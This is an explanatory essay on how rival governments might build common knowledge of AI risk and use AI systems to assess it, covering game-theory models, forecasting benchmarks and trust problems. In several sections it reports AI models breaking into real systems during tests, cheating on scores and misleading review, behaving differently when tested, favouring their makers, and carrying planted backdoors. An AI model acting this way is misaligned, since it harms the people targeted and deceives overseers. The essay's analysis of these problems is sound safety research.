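Two governments can have common knowledge of an assessment without anyone else knowing about it. If two leaders read it together privately and tell each other that they accept it, they have common knowledge of its contents. A secret bilateral assessment could be enough if they control all the relevant development and will stay in office. Secrecy would also keep other competitors from learning how advanced each side is.

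The people who have to hold back include company executives, military commanders and the next government. They may hear of the finding secondhand, or never, and each leader has to wonder what the rival's subordinates know. The problem is worse with more than two racers. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, and finds that coordination can still fail. If Washington met with Beijing, then Beijing with London, then London with Washington, all three governments might therefore be informed but still unable to rely on one another.

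Secrecy also makes it easier to deny having accepted the finding. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that people often speak indirectly so that they can deny what they meant, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*. A driver who hints at a bribe can deny it if the police officer turns out to be honest. A government may like a confidential assessment for the same reason, and a rival that realises this will be less confident that the government will show restraint. The two governments could compromise by publishing the conclusion and their acceptance of it while keeping the sensitive evidence private, though outsiders would then have to take more on trust.

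### What people do in experiments

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, examines how levels of knowledge affect behaviour. The researchers ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played online as butchers and bakers. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit, or make half of a hot dog, which paid more if the partner made the other half.

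The researchers varied what players knew about the conditions for making hot dogs. Some knew only that conditions were good. Some also knew that their partner knew this, and others knew that their partner knew that they knew. In the common-knowledge version, everyone heard the news over a loudspeaker. Thomas told the Harvard Gazette (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015) that about 15% of players tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50% when they had shared knowledge and 85% when they had common knowledge. A report of a later lecture by Pinker gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

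If governments behaved like these players and expected each other to do so, private knowledge would justify restraint only when c was above about 107. Shared knowledge would lower that threshold to 32, and common knowledge to about 19. The exact figures mean little for governments, because the players had little money at stake and no military advisers to consult. It is also unclear from the experiments whether players reasoned about each other's knowledge at all. De Freitas and colleagues point out that a public signal might simply trigger an urge to coordinate.

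People do much worse when they have to work out for themselves that common knowledge is missing. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time. They would like to meet in the canteen, but should go straight to their offices if either arrives at 9:00 or later. They incur a heavy penalty if they choose different places.

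Someone who arrives at 8:50 should avoid the canteen, because the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 should then avoid it too, because the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and gone to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies to every earlier arrival time, as it does to each message in the email game. The only safe plan is for both always to go to the office. Online players who did this would have had $9.80 of their initial $10 left after ten rounds.

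The 802 participants in the main experiments seldom followed it. They typically switched from the canteen to the office around 8:50, and players who arrived at 8:30 or earlier were very confident that their colleague would join them. The 680 online players kept an average of $2.36. More than half of them lost everything, and only 46 of the 340 pairs completed ten rounds with any money left. Students on a university course about AI and multi-agent systems did better but kept only 27% of their money.

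Rubinstein's unravelling is therefore a poor prediction of what people do. After two or three confirmed messages, many officials would probably feel safe enough to hold back, even if c were 25. That is encouraging for restraint, but they might not realise they were taking a risk. A country that holds back alone gets 19 in this case, when it could have got 35 by racing.

A reputation for trusting others also seems to matter. In an experiment from *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, players were labelled as high or low trusters. When both players knew each other's labels, they cooperated 67% of the time with high trusters and 27% with low trusters. Players also responded to their own labels, cooperating 59% of the time when they knew their partner saw them as high trusters and 25% when they knew their partner saw them as low trusters. A government that openly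 accepts a finding of danger might therefore change its own behaviour as well as its rival's.

### A shared but vague finding

In the games so far, a country either races or holds back. In practice, countries can hold back to different degrees, so rivals also need to know how much restraint is enough. Climate negotiators have faced the same problem, because emissions above some unknown level could cause a catastrophe.

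Suppose ten countries can each make cuts that cost them 1 per unit, and each will lose 50 if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. If everyone knows that the threshold is 100, and nine countries have cut 10 units each, the tenth can pay 10 to avoid losing 50, so the countries are in a coordination game.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Within this range, an extra unit of cuts reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 0.5 to the country that makes the cut, less than the cost of 1. Each unit is worth 5 to the group, but every country would rather leave the effort to others, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If research narrowed the range to between 80 and 120, leaving the average estimate unchanged, a unit would be worth 1.25 to the country that made it, and cooperation would be possible again.

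Laboratory groups behave much as this reasoning predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of crossing a known threshold made successful collective action "virtually assured". Uncertainty about the damage a catastrophe would do made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay brought back the prisoner's dilemma and reduced cooperation. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they predicted how narrow the range of possible thresholds must be for groups to cooperate, and players' behaviour changed sharply around that point.

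Promises also become less reliable when the threshold is uncertain. In threshold experiments of this kind, groups that know the threshold tend to contribute roughly what they propose and pledge. When players are uncertain about it, they pledge less than they propose, then contribute less than they pledge. Groups do particularly badly when they do not even know the odds of different thresholds, which is close to the position of AI developers. Groups do better when players signal early that they are willing to contribute.

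Two governments could therefore make it common knowledge that AI will become dangerous "somewhere in the next few generations of models" and get little restraint from it, because each developer could argue that its own next model was unlikely to be the dangerous one. This argument would be weaker if the finding named specific capabilities that current safety methods cannot handle. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero for negotiations to succeed, and that science could never achieve this. The uncertainty about AI looks no easier to remove, since there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from. But only a few companies build the most advanced AI systems, so restraint by one of them may reduce the danger from AI much more than one country's emissions cuts reduce the danger from climate change.

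### Why openness may not produce agreement

Aumann's 1976 paper also contains his agreement theorem. A prior is the probability that someone gives to an event before seeing the evidence. If two people have the same prior, and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they are based on different evidence. *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (Neeman, 1993) shows that if the two estimates are common p-belief instead, they can differ by at most 1 − p, which is 5 percentage points if p is 95%.

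Rivals who exchange honest estimates may not reach agreement, because the United States and China may not have the same prior. Suppose Country 1 initially gives severe danger a probability of 20% and Country 2 gives it 2%. If both believe the assessors are right nine times in ten, as in the earlier example, a report of severe danger raises Country 1's estimate to 69% but Country 2's to only 16%. They could announce these figures at a joint press conference and still disagree, without either being dishonest or irrational.

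Suppose also that c is 40 if the danger is severe and 10 if it is not. On average, Country 1 then estimates c at about 31 and Country 2 at about 15. Since 15 is below g, Country 2 will race whatever its rival does. Country 1 knows this, so it will race too. Common knowledge does not change the difference in priors, but more evidence can overcome it. A second, fully independent report with the same accuracy and conclusion would raise the two probabilities to 95% and 62%, and both countries' estimates of c would then be well above 16.

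Even people with the same prior can agree on a number without combining what they know. Suppose two people each see the result of a different fair coin toss and estimate the chance that the coins match. Each will say 50%. Their agreement is common knowledge, but if they told each other what they had seen, they would know the answer. Rivals should therefore exchange evidence as well as final probabilities wherever they can.

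### When everyone relies on the same signal

Public information can also carry too much weight. Morris and Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) models people who want their actions to match both the truth and what others are doing. A public signal helps with both aims because it is evidence about the truth and everyone has seen it. If the public signal and each person's private information are equally accurate, people who care only about the truth give them equal weight, but people who care equally about the truth and matching others give the public signal two-thirds of the weight. Any error in the public signal therefore affects everyone's decisions.

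Morris and Shin showed that making a public signal more accurate can sometimes leave people's actions further from the truth, because they then rely even less on what they know privately. The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that this can happen only if the public signal has less than an eighth of the precision of private information. A joint assessment that drew on the best evidence from both sides should be more precise than that, but one that negotiators had weakened until nobody objected might not be.

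The harm from a shared error depends on its direction. If c is 25 but the joint assessment puts it at 10, both countries will race and get 35 instead of 60. If c is 10 and the assessment puts it at 25, restraint becomes possible, and in RAND's model both countries gain from the mistake, getting 60 each instead of 50. But the model leaves out what people would lose by waiting longer for AI's benefits, and a government that considered this loss might resent a false alarm for years.

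Suppose each assessment has a 20% chance of missing a severe danger. If two governments rely on separate assessments whose errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that both will notice the danger and a 4% chance that both will miss it. If they rely on a single joint assessment, the chance that both will notice it rises to 80%, but the chance that both will miss it also rises, to 20%.

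## What AI systems can contribute to a risk assessment

If rivals all rely on one assessment, an error in it misleads all of them, so the quality of the assessors' work matters. Assessors have to define the question, gather evidence, test AI models, make forecasts, weigh arguments, and draft and update the findings. As of 2026, AI systems already do much of this work, and they roughly match the best human forecasters on short-range questions. Rivals most need to know how much safer a slower pace of AI development would be, and AI systems are much less proven at judging that.

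### Fixing the question

Forecasters need questions precise enough for everyone to agree later on the answer. "Is advanced AI dangerous?" is too vague. "Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2040?" is better, if the assessors define a catastrophe, but it doesn't help rivals choose a pace. For that, they need the probability and scale of harm at each speed, as in this invented example:

| Pace of development | Probability of catastrophe by 2040 | Loss to each country if it happens | Expected loss |
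|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 14% | 250 | 35 |
| Baseline | 4% | 250 | 10 |
| Long pause | 3% | 250 | 7.5 |

The expected losses from racing and from the baseline pace differ by 25. This difference is c in RAND's model, and mutual restraint would be stable because c is above 16. A long pause would add little. The assessors should also give a range. If the gap between 14% and 4% could really be anywhere from 4 to 16 percentage points, c could be anywhere from 10 to 40, and the rivals could not be sure that mutual restraint would be stable.

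Finally, the assessment should list the evidence that would change its figures, so that rivals know in advance what could make restraint unstable. For example, if a reliable way to detect deception in AI models cut the risk from racing to 8%, c would fall to 10 and restraint would no longer be stable.

AI systems can help write the questions for a risk assessment. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models now formulate their own questions about the future. People still have to decide which harms count and which speeds to compare.

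Even a precise question may be impossible to settle. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7%, partly because the country does not routinely count colds, so a halving would be hard to demonstrate. "Loss of control over AI" would be even harder to measure than the rate of colds.

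### Gathering evidence

An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled forecaster a week, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The article's author works with Preseen, a forecasting company whose agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. But such agents cannot always open web pages that people can read.

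Much of the best evidence about AI risk is in developers' own records, which are too large for people to read. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the AI agent that selected the transcripts had missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August, while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, and then found a fourth incident.

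Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. No human team could have read so much. However, Anthropic's first search shows that an AI can miss the cases an assessment needs. An AI can also search only the records that a company or ministry opens to it.

### Testing the models

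AI systems can now run safety research in addition to searching its results. In an August study from Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to correct ten known failings in small AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each failing, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then proposed training methods, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes at a time. A separate program scored each attempt on three to five standard tests. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret to check that each improvement was real.

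The leading method for each of the ten failings improved the model's score on the secret benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failings. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

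The study suggests that AI could speed up safety research on failings that researchers can already measure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this would increase v, the speed at which safety research raises the level of capability that people can manage. People still chose the failings and the benchmarks, and the agents need a benchmark to work towards. They therefore cannot address failings that nobody has noticed, and would find very rare ones difficult. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failings may appear only after days of work, so safety could improve more slowly than capability.

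The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor found these cases afterwards, but the agents were not trying hard to evade it. An agent more determined to cheat might tamper with the scoring itself.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it misbehaves 30% of the time in real use but 3% of the time in tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 8.4% of runs.

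Tests can also overstate the danger a model poses. When Anthropic re-created parts of the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped in a real one. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 had also called its surroundings a simulation, despite strong evidence that they were real.

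Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. One of its newer monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

### How good AI forecasters are

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average over all questions is the forecaster's score. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are two forecasters on four resolved questions:

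| Did it happen? | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 80% | 0.64 |
| **Average** | | **0.095** | | **0.164** |

B was closer on three of the four questions, but A has the better score because B was confidently wrong on the last. Four questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck, so serious comparisons use hundreds.

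ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on questions taken from prediction markets or generated from databases. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.117 for a model released in October 2024 and 0.102 for one tested a year later. The superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and the institute projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

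AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

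This comparison is weaker than a direct contest because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and adjusts for the difficulty of the different questions that AI systems now answer. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objected to this method before the July result. At that point superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where, according to Epoch AI, an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. According to *The copier line*, the human score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions. With so few, the two could be "statistically indistinguishable" even if there is a real gap. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

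In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only four months.

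Metaculus has also matched teams of professional forecasters against teams of the best bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that the professionals led in all four rounds from late 2024 to mid-2025, though one lead was small enough to be due to chance. Those bots used older models, but professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's leaderboard in May 2026.

AI forecasts are cheaper and faster than human ones, though not clearly more accurate. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Many developers of successful bots still review their bots' worst misses by hand, and some have found bots confusing units or treating open questions as settled.

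### Forecasting what a slower pace would do

The table of speeds requires a harder kind of forecast, because assessors must estimate what would happen under each of several policies, only one of which the rivals will choose. In a test about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Experts in that article expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse at such questions than top superforecasters.

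A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose clear warning signs appear in half of all possible futures. Where they appear, developers slow down 80% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 30% if they race and 15% if they slow down. Where no signs appear, developers slow down only 10% of the time, and the chance is 2% if they race and 1% if they slow down. Slowing down halves the risk in both cases, but across all these futures catastrophe follows about 13% of slowdowns and only 7% of races, because developers mostly slow down where the danger is greatest. A reader who took those two figures as the effect of slowing down would wrongly conclude that restraint was harmful.

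To avoid this, assessors need to compare futures that differ only in the pace of development. An AI can work through far more combinations of conditions than a human forecaster, but its results are hard to check because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

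AI progress seems unusually hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some experts think these misses are one large correlated error that may not recur. Others suspect that forecasters rely too much on past rates of change. If AI forecasters share this bias, a joint assessment that uses them might put the danger too far in the future. Telling AI forecasters to assume rapid progress does not help much, because they raise their estimates for every AI question without working out the implications.

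### Testing a system on hidden answers

Rivals need evidence that an AI's methods work before they give weight to its estimates. In his work for Forethought, Finnveden proposes scoring these methods on questions whose answers the AI has not seen, then applying the best ones to open questions.

Hiding the answers to past questions from a model is difficult. Telling it to ignore what it already knows is not enough. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to pretend ignorance scored very differently from models that actually lacked the knowledge. Online searches can also return articles written after the event. These problems cast some doubt on promising results from past questions. *AIA Forecaster* reports a Brier score of 0.108 on such questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*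 reports a score of 71.0 on 400 past questions, against 70.9 for superforecasters (here, higher is better).

A stricter test would use a model trained only on text from before a certain date, which Evans calls a vintage model in *Vintage Large Language Models*. Finnveden suggests going further and training models on text in date order, with forecasting questions along the way.

To extend the method to distant events, he proposes studying forecasts over months to learn how to make forecasts over years. People should be able to understand the lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed, because nobody could judge whether an unreadable set of instructions would also work for longer-range forecasts. He would also have some AIs try to mislead people subtly. If people failed to notice, they should not assume they would notice a deceptive AI adviser.

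### A catastrophe with no track record

No AI catastrophe is on record, so scoring past forecasts can't yet show who is good at predicting one. If one forecaster puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%, a year without one gives them Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 respectively (lower is better). Even if 10% is the right figure, there is a 35% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the first forecaster will then appear to have the better record.

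If rivals slow down because of a risk assessment and nothing goes wrong, they will never learn whether its predictions about racing were correct.

Assessors can score forecasts of nearer events, such as whether a new model will break out of its test environment or whether a safety method will still work on a larger model. A good record on such questions would make part of the assessment more credible. But someone would still have to judge how likely those events are to end in catastrophe. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes much of AI forecasters' success to detailed research into how often similar events have happened. They would have much less of this evidence for an unprecedented catastrophe.

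Forethought also warns that developers who cannot measure whether an argument is correct may train AI to produce arguments that people find satisfying. Such a system could become more persuasive but no more accurate, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Weighing arguments

Where there is no track record, the assessment depends on judging arguments. Some forecasting systems already combine several models' answers and use another model to examine their reasoning, but this does not guarantee real criticism. One successful bot developer complained that the model at the final stage was bad at being critical. People still have to decide which assumptions are plausible and how much weight to give an argument that nobody can test.

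Wei Dai doubts that AI will soon enough be good at judging whether an intelligence explosion can go safely. In an exchange with Goldhaber, he pointed out that AI needs far more data than people do to learn a skill. Plentiful data or feedback make up for this in fields such as games, mathematics and programming, but AI lags in philosophy and long-range strategy, and judging the safety of an intelligence explosion requires both. Dai asked whether researchers could improve AI's judgement in such fields without making AI much more capable in general.

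Goldhaber replied that they might curate better data and feedback on reasoning about unclear questions, though he had no examples ready. They could also build "meta-systems", in which several models and tools work together in a structured way. He thinks this is less likely to make the models themselves more capable.

The second idea has some support. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents working on one failing closed 23.3% of the safety gap when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they could not, although each figure comes from a single run. But both this research and forecasting tournaments provide frequent scores, so they show only that structure helps where feedback exists. Philosophy and long-range strategy provide much less feedback. Adding agents may also create new problems. Another study summarised by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective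 but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

### Drafting and updating

AI can draft an assessment quickly, and assessors can require it to commit to its methods before it sees the results. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper, then froze the text before testing. A second AI compared the paper with the code and rejected any method whose description was inaccurate or incomplete. Agents cheated in 39 cases, and in eight of those they tried to mislead this review. People should therefore check important claims against the evidence and take responsibility for the assessment's wording.

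People can misread the evidence too. In its first report on the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After further experiments, the company concluded that the reasoning had been biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

AI can repeat a forecast in minutes, which makes frequent updates practical. But a model becomes less accurate as its training data age, so assessors will want to replace it and will have to test the new one. They should also run both models on the same evidence for a while. Otherwise, if the estimated risk from racing fell from 14% to 8%, rivals could not tell whether the danger had fallen or the new model tended to give lower estimates.

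### Whether AI can assess the danger in time

Dai's question also affects when AI systems could help assess risk. If sound judgement about AI risk requires systems that learn from little data as well as people do, those systems would probably also be better at AI research. They might then be able to assess the danger only once they could cause it. Finnveden's partial answer is to make better use of abilities that models already have instead of giving them new ones.

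Astral Codex Ten puts general models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good supporting software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. If a specialised risk-assessment system had a similar lead, rivals would have less than a year to test it and act on its findings before general models caught up. The lead could be even shorter, because strategy offers much less feedback than forecasting.

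Some of the preparation can go only as fast as people work. Forethought recommends collecting examples of wise human decisions now and recording researchers' internal discussions as training data for later systems. Assessors could also start using today's AI to search records, run tests and forecast near-term events, while people make the judgements that nobody yet knows how to score.

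## Why a rival would or would not trust the system

Even a moderate suspicion of rigging can make an accurate assessment much less persuasive. In the earlier example, a warning raised a government's estimate of severe danger from 20% to 69%. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that someone built the system to warn regardless of the evidence, the same warning raises its estimate only to 39%. A good forecasting record would not remove the suspicion, because a system could be rigged only on questions about AI and still forecast elections well.

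### The developer's interests

The companies best able to build an AI assessor also sell AI. Goldhaber expects many of them to have a strong incentive to push subtly against concern about catastrophic risk. He also warns of "truth-washing", in which many groups claim that their AI is truthful and outsiders can't tell which claims to believe.

There is some evidence that models favour their makers. For *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourably the models discussed each company. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker more favourably than the others. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. In one exchange, the researchers asked a DeepSeek model whether DeepSeek needed more regulation after OpenAI accused it of improperly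 harvesting data. The model answered no, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits for scraping copyrighted material.

An ordinary user would be unlikely to notice such a bias, which became clear only across thousands of answers. Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended it, but a rival government would probably assume they had.

A model that defends its maker's reputation may still give unbiased probabilities. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether a social media post mentioning a model's maker changed the model's estimate of the chance of reaching AGI with large language models by 2035. Two OpenAI models did not favour OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower probability when the post mentioned Google. The test is narrow, but it suggests that rivals should check a system's probabilities separately from its commentary.

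### Country and language

Models also differ by country of origin. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek on 50 questions about international affairs and found that each reflected the perspective of its home country.

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested five Chinese models, five American and one European on seven issues that divide the United States and China. They asked each model to agree or disagree with a statement and then with its reverse. One statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. If a model agrees with both versions, its two scores cancel out, so a general tendency to agree is not counted as a position on the issue.

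On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American models +0.12. All five Chinese models leaned towards China, while the American ones fell on both sides of neutral. The gap was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and narrowest on the role of the dollar, at 0.14. On technology and semiconductors it was 0.84.

Language mattered about as much as origin. All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English, by 0.84 points on average. Portuguese shifted them by only 0.12, which suggests that the Mandarin shift comes mostly from the Chinese text in their training data.

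Language also affects which sources an AI cites. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that state-controlled media made up 16.7% of AI systems' citations to a country's own outlets when users asked in the national language, and 6.0% when they asked in English. Washington and Beijing could therefore ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get answers based on different evidence. Assessors could guard against this by asking every question in both languages and comparing the answers.

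Models seem to disagree much less about the danger of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher answers than models from American developers, roughly the difference between 12% and 10%. Kauk used a single English prompt, so the gap might differ in Mandarin.

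### Flattery and persuasion

If two governments consult systems that flatter their users, each may get its own opinion back with better arguments. Testing both a statement and its reverse exposes part of this problem. The European model in Guey and colleagues' study was neutral, but it agreed with so many statements that a one-sided test could have made it look biased. This method measures a tendency to agree with any statement, which is not quite the same as flattery. To test for flattery, assessors could submit identical evidence in the name of each government and see whether the findings change.

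A rival's experts may also worry that the system will talk them into something false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In one, people discussed British policy by text with an AI or a human, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and researched them in advance. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

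The researchers had told the AI which position to argue, so an official who finds such a system convincing has learned little about whether it is right.

Most of the AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Rivals could impose a similar limit by replacing live conversation with short written claims that experts have time to check. But this would not make the system harmless, since the coached debaters still shifted opinion by almost ten points.

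### Hidden tampering

A developer, or a spy on its staff, could give a model a backdoor by training it to behave normally until it receives a particular phrase or type of question. If the backdoor affects one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random questions would miss it about 90% of the time. Testers are even less likely to find it if the trigger is something they would never think to try.

Joint development doesn't remove this risk. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, warn that a rival could plant a backdoor in shared verification tools and use it to fake compliance. Their paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggests developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

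### Why a rival's warning counts for little

Even if nobody has tampered with a system, the government that owns it may want to mislead its rival. A laggard gains time to catch up if the leader overestimates the danger and slows down. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much such a message can convey when the two sides want different things.

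Suppose the danger could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the laggard knows the true figure. The leader wants to slow down by an amount equal to the danger. The laggard always wants the leader to slow down by 0.1 more than that. If the leader believed the laggard's exact figures, the laggard would add 0.1 to each one, so the leader can't believe exact figures. At best, the laggard can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If the laggard wants the leader to slow down by an extra 0.25 or more, nothing it says about the danger is credible.

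A warning from the leader's own system is more persuasive because the leader has less reason to want it. Suppose the laggard's system would warn of danger 95% of the time if the danger were severe and 80% of the time if it were not, while the leader's system would warn 60% of the time if the danger were severe and 5% of the time if it were not. If a government initially put the chance of severe danger at 20%, a warning from the laggard's system would raise its estimate to 23%, and one from the leader's system would raise it to 75%. Reassurance is more persuasive when it comes from the laggard's system. If that system gave no warning, the estimate would fall to about 6%, compared with about 10% if the leader's system gave none.

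The leader may have its own motive for warning of a risk, since a joint pause might preserve its advantage. Its warning is most credible if it also gives something up, for instance by delaying its own next system.

### What each side could check

A rival has more reason to trust an assessment it can check. A developer could release its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The rival could then run the model on its own computers, ask it anything and study its internal workings. If the developer also released the training data, the rival could look for slanted sources.

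Forethought notes that the training data are valuable and too extensive to check easily. A developer might instead publish the short set of principles it used to train the model, or explain how it collected and filtered text from the internet. Outsiders would still have to believe the explanation, so Finnveden suggests outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. A rival with its own AI industry could also repeat key experiments, or even an entire training run. A government without those resources would have to rely on the system's record or on people it trusts.

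He also suggests that the system could justify each answer in enough detail for people to check every step. If the steps held up, it would matter less why the system gave that answer. This would work best for calculations and factual claims, but the most important parts of a risk assessment are often judgements, and the argument for a judgement can be reasonable at every step and still omit the strongest objection.

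A rival that repeats an assessment may also get a different result, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kauk asked every question five times. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a single estimate had a reliability of 0.54, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.85. Rivals should therefore agree on how many runs to average. Otherwise, a difference due to chance could look like cheating.

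All these checks are more useful if both sides accept the method before anyone knows its answer, as Finnveden advises. It may be too late to do this for the most general question, the risk of extinction, because an official can already ask a public model and get an answer of around 10%. But nobody knows what value a carefully tested system would give for c, the extra danger from racing, so rivals could still agree on how to estimate it.

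### An AI that reads secrets without revealing them

Some of the best evidence may be too sensitive for either side to show the other. Rivals could give it to an AI that serves as a confidential intermediary. The AI would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The chip can produce cryptographic proof of which program it is running.

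Both governments would first inspect and approve the program. Each would then encrypt its secret test results so that only the sealed chip could read them. The AI would compare the results, release a conclusion in a form agreed in advance, and delete the rest. It might report only that both countries have systems above a certain level of danger.

The two governments would have to trust the chip. American companies design many of the leading chips, which would worry Beijing. Researchers have also broken into several of them. In 2018, for example, the Foreshadow attack extracted secrets from the sealed areas of Intel processors. The rivals could run the same program on chips from both countries and accept a result only if the outputs matched, but someone who broke into either chip could still expose the secrets.

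The AI also could not identify what a government had left out. If it helped to negotiate a pause as well, each side might misstate what it was willing to accept. This problem has no perfect solution even between a buyer and a seller. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under quite general conditions, no procedure can give both an incentive to be honest and still complete every worthwhile deal without outside money.

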